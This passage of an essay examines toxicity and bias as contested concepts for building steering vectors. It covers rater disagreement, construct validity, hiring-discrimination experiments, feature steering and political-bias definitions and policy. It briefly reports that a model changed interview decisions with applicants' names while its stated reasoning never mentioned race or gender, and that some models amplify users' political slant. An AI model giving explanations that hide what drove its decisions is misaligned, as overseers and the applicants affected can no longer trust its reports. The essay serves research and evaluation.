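| The concept expresses a value judgement, crediting something with an achievement | Partly. It is a value judgement, but a negative one |
| What it describes has several parts | Yes. Rudeness, disrespect and the effect on readers all count |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes. Some raters care most about swearing, others about prejudice |
| Its application can change in unforeseen ways | Yes. Some groups have reclaimed words that used to be insults |
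| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own | Partly. Many raters recognise that others may be offended when they are not, but they do not argue with each other |
| All sides trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept | Doubtful |
| Continued competition between the sides helps to develop what was valuable in the exemplar | Doubtful |

Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish one contested concept from two concepts that share a name. People who argue about democracy can often point to the same historical examples and claim to continue them. Toxicity has no comparable examples. Everyone may accept the 30 insults as clear cases, but because toxicity is bad, rival groups don't treat those cases as an achievement to carry on.

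Toxicity therefore doesn't meet Gallie's full definition. It still fits the weaker description of a contested concept used here, because competent users disagree about when it applies even when they agree on the facts. The doubt about the last two conditions also suggests that some of the disagreement may be confusion between two concepts, such as crude language and hostility towards a group. Labelling them separately would remove that confusion, but people would still disagree about which hostile remarks are acceptable.

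### Alternatives to the majority label

Clearer guidelines are the most obvious remedy. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, relabelled offensive language using prescriptive guidelines, which tell raters what to count as offensive instead of asking for their impressions. Human raters and language models agreed more often than in the original datasets. Guidelines can prevent mistakes, for example by explaining that a reclaimed slur may be friendly, and they can make a vague boundary more precise. But when raters disagree about what should count as offensive, guidelines only replace the raters' judgement with the guideline writer's. High agreement then does not establish that the labels measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity).

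Detailed definitions have not always prevented bias either. Sap and colleagues point out in *Annotators with Attitudes* that several older datasets had such definitions, yet researchers still found bias against African American English in some of them. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes a more intensive procedure where raters with different viewpoints label comments, discuss them and try again. Discussion should expose misunderstandings that written instructions miss, but it could also make raters in the minority give in. Agreement would rise in either case, so the increase alone can't show which one happened.

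A second approach is to keep each rater's label. In the example with 100 comments, suppose a share p of the raters calls the dialect remarks toxic, and each remark counts as toxic to that extent in the averages. The difference in means then changes gradually:

| Share of raters who object to the dialect remarks | Majority label | Proportional label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | (1, −0.29) | (0.79, 0.02) |
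| 60% | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.71, 0.15) |

Proportional labels make the direction much less sensitive to who happened to take part. But the result is a compromise that neither group would choose. If the disagreement is genuine, it may be better to compute a direction for each group and let the user select one. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* similarly argues for tuning classifiers to different users' views.

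A researcher could adapt CARE, the method of Karlekar and colleagues, by treating groups of raters as the contexts. The shared direction would then mostly contain what the groups agree on, and the correction for each group would show where that group differs. This would require enough labels from every group, and 3 to 10 raters per comment are too few to represent many groups. Civil Comments includes individual ratings, so a researcher could at least group the raters by how they answered across many comments.

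#### Choosing the raters

A platform could also select a panel to suit its purpose, for example by asking people who speak a dialect to judge comments written in it. These raters would misunderstand fewer phrases. The "you" in the definition would then refer to members of this group, and the labels would reflect what they find toxic.

Choosing raters by race alone may not change the labels much. Black raters found the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 versus 3.59 on a five-point scale), and the two groups did not differ significantly on the posts in African American English. Raters' attitudes predicted the ratings better, but a researcher who selects raters by attitude largely determines the result in advance. This can be legitimate if she discloses it. A forum for victims of racist abuse has good reason to give more weight to raters who consider hate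 speech harmful, and a forum for political debate might choose differently. Steering a general-purpose chatbot by either forum's labels would impose that forum's view on users who never joined it.

#### Narrower concepts

The last option is to replace toxicity with more specific concepts. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) introduced separate labels for hostility, condescension, sarcasm, dismissiveness and unfair generalisations, among others. A user can then steer against condescension without also steering against swearing. The dataset also includes a trustworthiness score for each rater, which helps to filter out careless answers. If these scores depend on agreement with other raters, they should be used with caution, because raters with a considered minority view would also score low.

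The tweets that Sap and colleagues analysed in 2019 offer some evidence that narrower labels correlate less with dialect. In one collection, African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with "offensive" but −0.06 with "hate speech". In the other, the correlation was 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". Hate speech was much rarer than the broader categories. Rarity alone can make a correlation smaller, but it wouldn't explain the change of sign.

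Narrower labels can also leave raters disagreeing about which label applies. In the survey of online comments, even participants who all considered a comment toxic disagreed about which kind of toxicity it was. Threats are among the better candidates for a narrower label, because whether a comment announces violence against someone depends less on the reader's values than whether it is disrespectful. Raters would still need to know the context and the dialect to distinguish a threat from a joke or a song lyric.

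## Bias: competing definitions and their measures

People who want to "remove bias" from a model may not agree on what to examine, whereas people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic are at least judging the same comment. Some compare error rates between groups, while others look for stereotypes in single sentences, compare decisions about matched applicants, or check answers to political questions for slant. To find a concept direction, a researcher needs examples with and without the concept, and only some of these definitions provide them.

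### Four targets and one hiring prompt

Suppose an employer gives a language model this prompt with every application: "You screen applicants for a software job. Should we interview this person? Answer yes or no, and explain in one sentence." Here is what each definition would count as biased.

| Target | Positive example (biased) | Negative example (unbiased) |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates | A set of decisions that invites 90% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women | A set that invites the same share of both |
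| Unequal treatment of matched people | Two résumés that differ only in the name and get different answers | Two such résumés that get the same answer |
| Stereotyped associations | "She would be a warm presence in the office" | "She has maintained a large codebase for six years" |
| Political slant | An explanation that adds the model's own view on diversity policy | An explanation that sticks to the application |

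Only the definitions in the last two rows apply to a single text, whose activation can serve as an example for a probe. In the first two rows, bias is a relation between several decisions, so no single activation can be a positive example. Researchers who target these kinds of bias usually label something else, such as the applicant's gender, and expect that removing it will make the decisions more equal.

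The targets can also conflict. Suppose there are 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women among the applicants. 45 of the men have worked without a break, but only 30 of the women have. The model ignores names and invites everyone without a gap in their employment. It treats matched people identically, but it invites 90% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women. To reach 90% for the women with the same information, it would have to invite three quarters of the women with gaps and still reject the men with gaps. Two matched résumés would then get different answers. (The model could ignore gaps altogether, but if they say anything about qualifications, it would invite more unqualified people.)

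Neither choice affects the stereotypes, because the model can invite both women and men while calling every woman warm and every man a strong engineer. Political slant depends partly on how one sees the first conflict. Some people would call the allowance for women discrimination and others a correction for discrimination, so a model that defends either view in its explanation has taken a side.

### From a word to a measurement

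*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought a framework for such problems from the social sciences to computing. A construct is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care. Measuring it requires assuming a link to something observable, and that assumption can be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers are meaningful and useful.

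One of their examples is software that American health systems use to select patients for extra care. It predicts how much each patient will cost and treats this as a measure of need. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, and the example fails several of them:

- **Face validity:** The numbers should look plausible. They do here, since sick people usually cost more.
- **Content validity:** The measure should cover the construct and nothing else. Costs also depend on access to care.
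- **Convergent validity:** It should agree with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Agreement with another measure based on costs would prove little.
- **Discriminant validity:** It should not vary with unrelated things. In one system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average.
- **Predictive validity:** It should predict related facts. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.
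- **Hypothesis validity:** It should support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct.
- **Consequential validity:** Using it should not have unacceptable effects. Here, it directed help away from Black patients.

Fairness is a construct that Jacobs and Wallach call essentially contested, in Gallie's sense. They argue that many technical debates about fairness are really debates about values. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a high rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

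A score can't generally satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose police later arrest 50 out of 100 defendants in one group and 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups, the program flags 80% of those who will be arrested and 20% of those who will not, so the error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 40 + 10 people, and 80% of them are arrested later. In the second it flags 16 + 16, and only 50% are. The same flag is much weaker evidence against someone in the second group. More data would not settle which standard to prefer. (COMPAS also counts arrests as crimes, so part of any difference between groups may come from policing.)

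Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this approach to evaluations of generative AI. They distinguish four levels, shown here for the hiring prompt:

1. **Background concept:** everything that people mean by unfair hiring.
2. **Systematised concept:** an explicit definition, such as the difference in interview rates between résumés that differ only in the race a name suggests.
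3. **Measurement instruments:** the résumés, the names, the wording of the prompt and the rule for counting answers.
4. **Measurements:** for example, a difference of 11 percentage points.

Moving from the first level to the second means deciding what matters, which people without technical training can help do. Moving from the second to the third raises technical questions, such as whether the names also suggest an applicant's age. Wallach and colleagues want to keep these two debates separate so that the choice of definition isn't hidden in the code. In their example, they measure text that demeans a social group by counting specific patterns, such as comparisons of the group to animals or a disease, and they point out that a colleague might immediately see that the list omits slurs.

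This way of working is still uncommon. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes construct validity as central to measurement but neglected in AI evaluation.

### What researchers have called bias

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) compares the harms that motivated 146 papers on bias in language technology with what those papers measured or tried to reduce. Thirty papers were motivated by the unfair distribution of jobs, credit or other resources, but only four had a technique that addressed this. Stereotyping motivated 50 papers, and 58 had a technique that addressed it. Twenty-three papers gave only a vague motivation or none.

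Three different findings have been called "racial bias". In one, a model placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. In another, a program rated the emotion in a sentence differently depending on the name in it. The third concerned how toxicity detectors scored text in African American English. A concept direction that fixed one of these might have no effect on the others. The second and third also concern different people, since the second is about people mentioned in a text and the third is about its writers.

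Many papers justified work on stereotypes by pointing to later effects, for instance on résumé screening, without measuring those effects. Blodgett and colleagues consider stereotypes harmful in their own right and ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four stereotyping benchmarks made of paired sentences, including WinoBias, which SPLINCE's developers also used. Two of the others, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its partner. The paper found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they measured, and that many pairs were faulty. Some contained no harmful stereotype, and in others the two sentences differed in more than the social group.

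Suppose a benchmark contrasts "The Norwegian cooked salmon" with "The Kenyan cooked salmon", a made-up pair in the spirit of the title. A model that assigns a higher probability to the first sentence has learned something about national diets, and it is hard to see who is harmed. If the benchmark counts this as stereotyping, it will rate a model that has learned less about national diets as less biased.

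Faults like these can carry over into an intervention, because researchers build steering vectors from the same kind of material. *BiasGym* (2025) starts with paragraphs that express a stereotype, has a language model write an unbiased counterpart to each, and averages the differences in activation. If the counterparts are also more cautious or polite, the vector includes those traits too. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) tried 50 sets of contrasting examples for each type of bias, including racial, gender and age bias, and found that combining several vectors worked better than using single ones. As with Noël's wordings, averaging would not remove a fault that all the sets share.

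### A bias vector for image classifiers

*No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) addresses the first target, unequal error rates. Most blond people in the CelebA photographs are women, and a classifier trained on these photographs often fails to label blond men as blond. Gupta and colleagues compute a "bias vector" within one class by subtracting the smaller group's mean activation from the larger group's, in this case blond men's from blond women's. They then project this direction out of the classifier's activations without retraining the classifier.

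Taking the difference within one class keeps the class out of the vector, as when Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on a single task class. But the vector still includes any other differences between blond women and blond men in these photographs, such as make-up or portrait style.

The edit has two versions. One picks the single most effective direction on a validation set and removes it everywhere. The other removes a separate direction at each layer and position. The table shows accuracy on the worst-off group.

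| Task, and the class that supplied the vector | Unedited | One direction removed | Separate directions removed | Retrained for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, from waterbirds | 62.5% | 75.9% | 78.2% | 91.4% |
| Bird type, from landbirds | 62.5% | 76.5% | 84.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour, from blond people | 47.8% | 64.8% | 62.2% | 88.9% |
| Gender, from men | 74.3% | 79.7% | 51.0% | 81.6% |
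| Gender, from women | 74.3% | 76.5% | 47.1% | 81.6% |

In the last two rows, the classifier predicts gender and the unwanted property is age. Removing a separate direction at every layer lowered the worst group's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and also lowered average accuracy. This is probably because the network uses some of the same features for age and gender, so erasing one damages the other. Removing the single direction improved the worst group's accuracy in all five rows and lowered average accuracy only for hair colour, from 94.9% to 94.2%.

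Retraining did even better, by a wide margin for birds and hair colour. The bias vector's advantage is that it takes little compute, although it still needs group labels for the training images.

"Bias" here means low accuracy for the worst-off group, which is different from unequal error rates. A classifier that gets half of every group right has equal error rates but is useless, and one that gets 84% of one group and 99% of another right may be preferable. Gupta and colleagues did not test matched pairs, so their results don't show whether the edited classifier would give the same answer if only the person's gender changed.

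### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The most convincing success comes from the second target. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from the information technology sector and changed only the names, to suggest that the applicant was Black or white and male or female. They measured bias as the difference between these groups in how often a model recommended an interview.

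Earlier studies had found that instructing a model not to discriminate was enough to remove such differences. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for simple prompts, where four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and the description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions against bias, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

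The gaps were hard to predict. With the description of Meta's culture, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, then came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases in the description such as "people from all backgrounds" caused the gaps, but deleting them made little difference.

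The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Checking only the text for bias, as one would for stereotypes or political slant, would have missed this.

#### Moving everyone to the midpoint

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks took directions for race and gender from a different dataset, made up of short decision scenarios that a language model had written. They calculate the difference in means between, for example, the scenarios with white and with Black people, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u. With r₊ and r₋ for the two group averages, the midpoint along u is

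b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

and the edit is

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

Suppose the averages along the race direction are 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2. An application at 3.4 and another at 0.8 would both move to 2. Ordinary erasure would move both to 0, a value that later layers may never have received. In early trials, erasure to zero worked for two of the models but stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

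The edit has no guarantee like LEACE's. Because u is computed by dividing by the standard deviations, it generally points in a slightly different direction from the difference in group means, so some of that difference can remain at any one layer. The evidence for the method is therefore its effect on the models' decisions. Karvonen and Marks applied it at every layer and every token, and the remaining gap was below 2.5 points in all the scenarios they tested and usually below 1.

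The side effects were small for most models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral lost 0.1 percentage points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In settings without bias, the share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

#### What the directions contain

The race direction came from invented scenarios but worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that it did not depend on the format of its training examples. Karvonen and Marks also tested it on a racial cue they had not used to build it. They removed the names and added membership in an alumni network, either of a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or of a mostly white one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured applicants from the historically Black universities, and the edit removed most of the gap.

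They take this as their best evidence that the models were inferring race from the university, but acknowledge that a university can also signal prestige or region. The evidence would be weaker if the race direction also captured attributes like these. For example, first names can suggest social class as well as race, so a direction built from them might respond to both.

Whether two résumés form a matched pair is a matter of judgement when they list different universities. Unlike a different name, a different university may indicate a difference in qualifications, and an employer who thinks one of the programmes is better would say that the edit removed information about them. Karvonen and Marks chose universities of similar standing to avoid this objection. It would be harder to answer for an affiliation such as the National Society of Black Engineers, which could be evidence of professional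 commitment.

They aim only to stop race and gender from affecting a decision, not to remove every association with them from the model, which might still link nurses with caregiving. They also list several limits. The tests mostly had no job descriptions and covered only two races and two genders. The data doesn't record which applicants could do the job, so the experiment can't show whether the edited models recognise qualified people from each group equally often. The edit needs access to a model's activations, so they could try it only on the open models.

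### Features that change other biases

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is mainly about stereotypes. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias or politics, and measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about short scenarios. Often the scenario doesn't contain the answer, and a model counts as biased if it relies on a stereotype to answer, for example by assuming that the older of two people is the forgetful one.

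For steering strengths between −5 and 5, the model's general abilities stayed mostly intact. Within this range, the features had effects that their names would not have predicted:

- Raising the feature "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%.
- Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected. But it also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9.
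- Raising "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%.

The first result makes sense given how the feature was named. An automated method names features like this one after the texts in which they are active. This one is active in discussions of gender bias, which can condemn bias, display it or quote someone else. The positive examples are texts about the topic, and nobody has labeled which of them are biased.

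The second result is a failure of discriminant validity if the feature is supposed to represent views on abortion only. But in American politics, views on abortion tend to go with views on other issues, and the feature might represent a broader conservative outlook that shows most clearly in texts about abortion. Anthropic's researchers found that changing the model's opinions through the prompt had comparable side effects. The model has therefore probably learned the link between the topics, and a cleaner set of examples might not remove it.

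The features for neutrality and multiple perspectives look more useful, since they lowered bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ. They may do this by making the model more likely to answer that it can't tell, which is correct whenever the scenario leaves the question open. The neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy, which would fit this explanation, but the multiple perspectives feature did not lower it. The researchers warn that they used only multiple-choice tests, took ten noisy samples per question, and tested a tiny fraction of the model's millions of features.

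It is also unclear what an unbiased answer would be when stereotypes match statistics. The appendix to *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows continuations of "I asked the nurse a question, and" from the unsteered model. Most of them refer to the nurse as "she", and most nurses are women. Someone who objects to the stereotype may want "he" and "she" equally often, while others may want the true proportion or prefer sentences that don't mention gender. Each would label a different set of continuations as positive.

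### Political slant

Three definitions of political bias appeared within four months in 2025. They differ in what one has to examine in order to apply them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures bias in individual responses. It uses about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". Another model grades the answers. The paper counts five things as bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when several are legitimate, and refusing to answer without good reason.

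Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's responses to two opposing requests, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and for the Republicans'. The model is even-handed if both responses have similar depth, engagement and quality of evidence. The paper also measures how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or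 can readily see them. This last rule depends on the developer's intent, so testing a model's responses is not enough to establish whether the developer has complied.

A model can be biased under one definition and not under another. Suppose a model answers an angry liberal with an angry liberal speech and an angry conservative with an equally good conservative one. The model is even-handed under Anthropic's main measure, but both answers are biased under OpenAI's because they amplify the user's slant. Whether the model is biased under the order depends largely on whether the users' questions count as having prompted the judgements.

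#### The scores

OpenAI scores bias from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The company reported 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30% less bias for the two GPT-5 models. Bias appeared mostly with emotionally charged questions, and liberal ones increased it more than conservative ones. In a sample of real use, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any political bias. This figure is low partly because most people ask about things other than politics, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles political questions.

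Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of them, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Only some of the models had their usual system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot), which Anthropic notes can make a real difference.

Each company graded its own models with one of its own models. Anthropic checked its grader by having GPT-5 grade some of the same responses, and the two agreed 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement shows that the grading is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models as judges, separates reliability from validity. Two models trained on similar texts could agree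 because they share a view of what counts as balanced.

Anthropic's post acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that other measures might give quite different results.

#### Turning a definition into a steering vector

None of the three documents proposes steering, but OpenAI's definition supplies labelled examples from which a steering vector could be built. The positive examples are responses that the grader marks as biased, and the negative examples are the reference responses that the company wrote as models of objectivity. Suppose left-leaning answers have a value of +1 along some direction in the model, right-leaning answers −1, and the references 0. If 60% of the biased responses lean left, because liberal questions have more influence, their average is +0.2. The "bias" vector then contains some left-wing slant, and subtracting it moves a neutral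 answer to the right. Using equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning answers would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which way each answer leans.

Even-handedness, like equal treatment, is a property of pairs of responses, so no single response can be a positive example of it. Copying the hiring study by moving every answer to the midpoint between Democratic and Republican texts would define neutrality as the average of two American parties, regardless of the user's country or the question. The Anthropic steering study made a similar assumption when it described a shift from 32% to 50% anti-abortion answers as a move towards neutrality, although a model that picked its answers at random would also reach 50%.

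#### Facts, values and the order's list

All three definitions make an exception for facts. OpenAI allows factual disagreement with the user, Anthropic wants several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and the order puts accuracy first. The exception is sensible because a model should not give equal time to a false claim about vaccines. But the political dispute then becomes one about what counts as established.

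Some clear cases support the order. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in response to "DEI requirements", which most people would call an error, whatever their politics. It also counts discrimination by race or sex as a form of DEI, so the hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found would be objectionable under the order too.

The order's list of objectionable content is much broader, however, and includes "unconscious bias", "systemic racism" and the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation". The first two are partly empirical claims that social scientists study, and officials could disagree about whether an accurate summary of that research is a violation or truth-seeking. The third might cover a vector that makes a model write "he" and "she" equally often for nurses. A supporter could reply that the order only forbids manipulating answers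 in favour of such ideas, so a model could still explain them, and that developers can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

#### From the order to contracts

After the order, the White House budget office (OMB) issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), telling agencies to put the two principles into their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026 and to let employees report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy issued a letter on carrying out the memo, also titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

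The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, also drafted a clause for AI purchases. On 3 August 2026, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups welcomed some changes to the draft but asked the agency to drop the "unbiased AI" requirements because they were ill-defined. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the same requirements among the complaints from technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia.

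GSA issued the clause on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the clause includes some of the changes that industry groups had requested and took effect on 19 October. Harper (2026) reported on 23 October, in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, that the Pentagon had followed with its own guidance on the two principles. A contested definition of bias is now a condition of sale. Under the order, a supplier that violates this condition and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

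### When a narrow definition is enough

People can fix a hiring model without first settling what fairness means. Karvonen and Marks have a good case for their intervention because they measure whether an applicant gets an interview, which is what matters to the applicant. People who disagree about a great deal else also accept this target. A decision that changes with the applicant's race is objectionable under both anti-discrimination law and the executive order. The definition leaves out much of what "bias" can mean, but it is hard to think of anyone who would want the 11-point gap back for that reason.

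This argument is weaker for the stereotype tests. A lower BBQ score is a narrow and clearly stated result, but a multiple-choice answer on a benchmark harms nobody. The score matters only if it predicts how the model treats people elsewhere, and Blodgett and colleagues found this gap between measure and harm in many papers. Before relying on a vector that lowers the score, a developer would need to test it on the behaviour that prompted the concern.

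Researchers who use a narrow definition of bias also need to test against the definitions it leaves out. The Anthropic researchers found the effect of "gender bias awareness" on age bias only because they ran every evaluation on every feature. A hiring evaluation should also include applicants whose later performance is known, to show whether the midpoint edit changes how many qualified people from each group the model finds.

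For political slant, the best candidates are specific behaviours. A rule that a chatbot should not volunteer its own opinion on abortion is clear enough for both sides to test. The rule would justify an intervention against volunteered opinions, but not a claim that the model is neutral, because the model could still present facts selectively. The difference between withholding opinions and being neutral matters more as more people use the same chatbot, since they have not agreed to one definition and many can't choose another.

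Stating the definition of bias lets people object to it, but some conflicts remain even when everyone understands the choice. An employer who adopts the midpoint edit could tell applicants that, in tests, changing the name on a résumé altered interview rates by less than 2.5 percentage points. A qualified woman with a gap in her employment might still have a lower chance of an interview than most qualified men, and the employer would have to defend counting the gap against her on other grounds.
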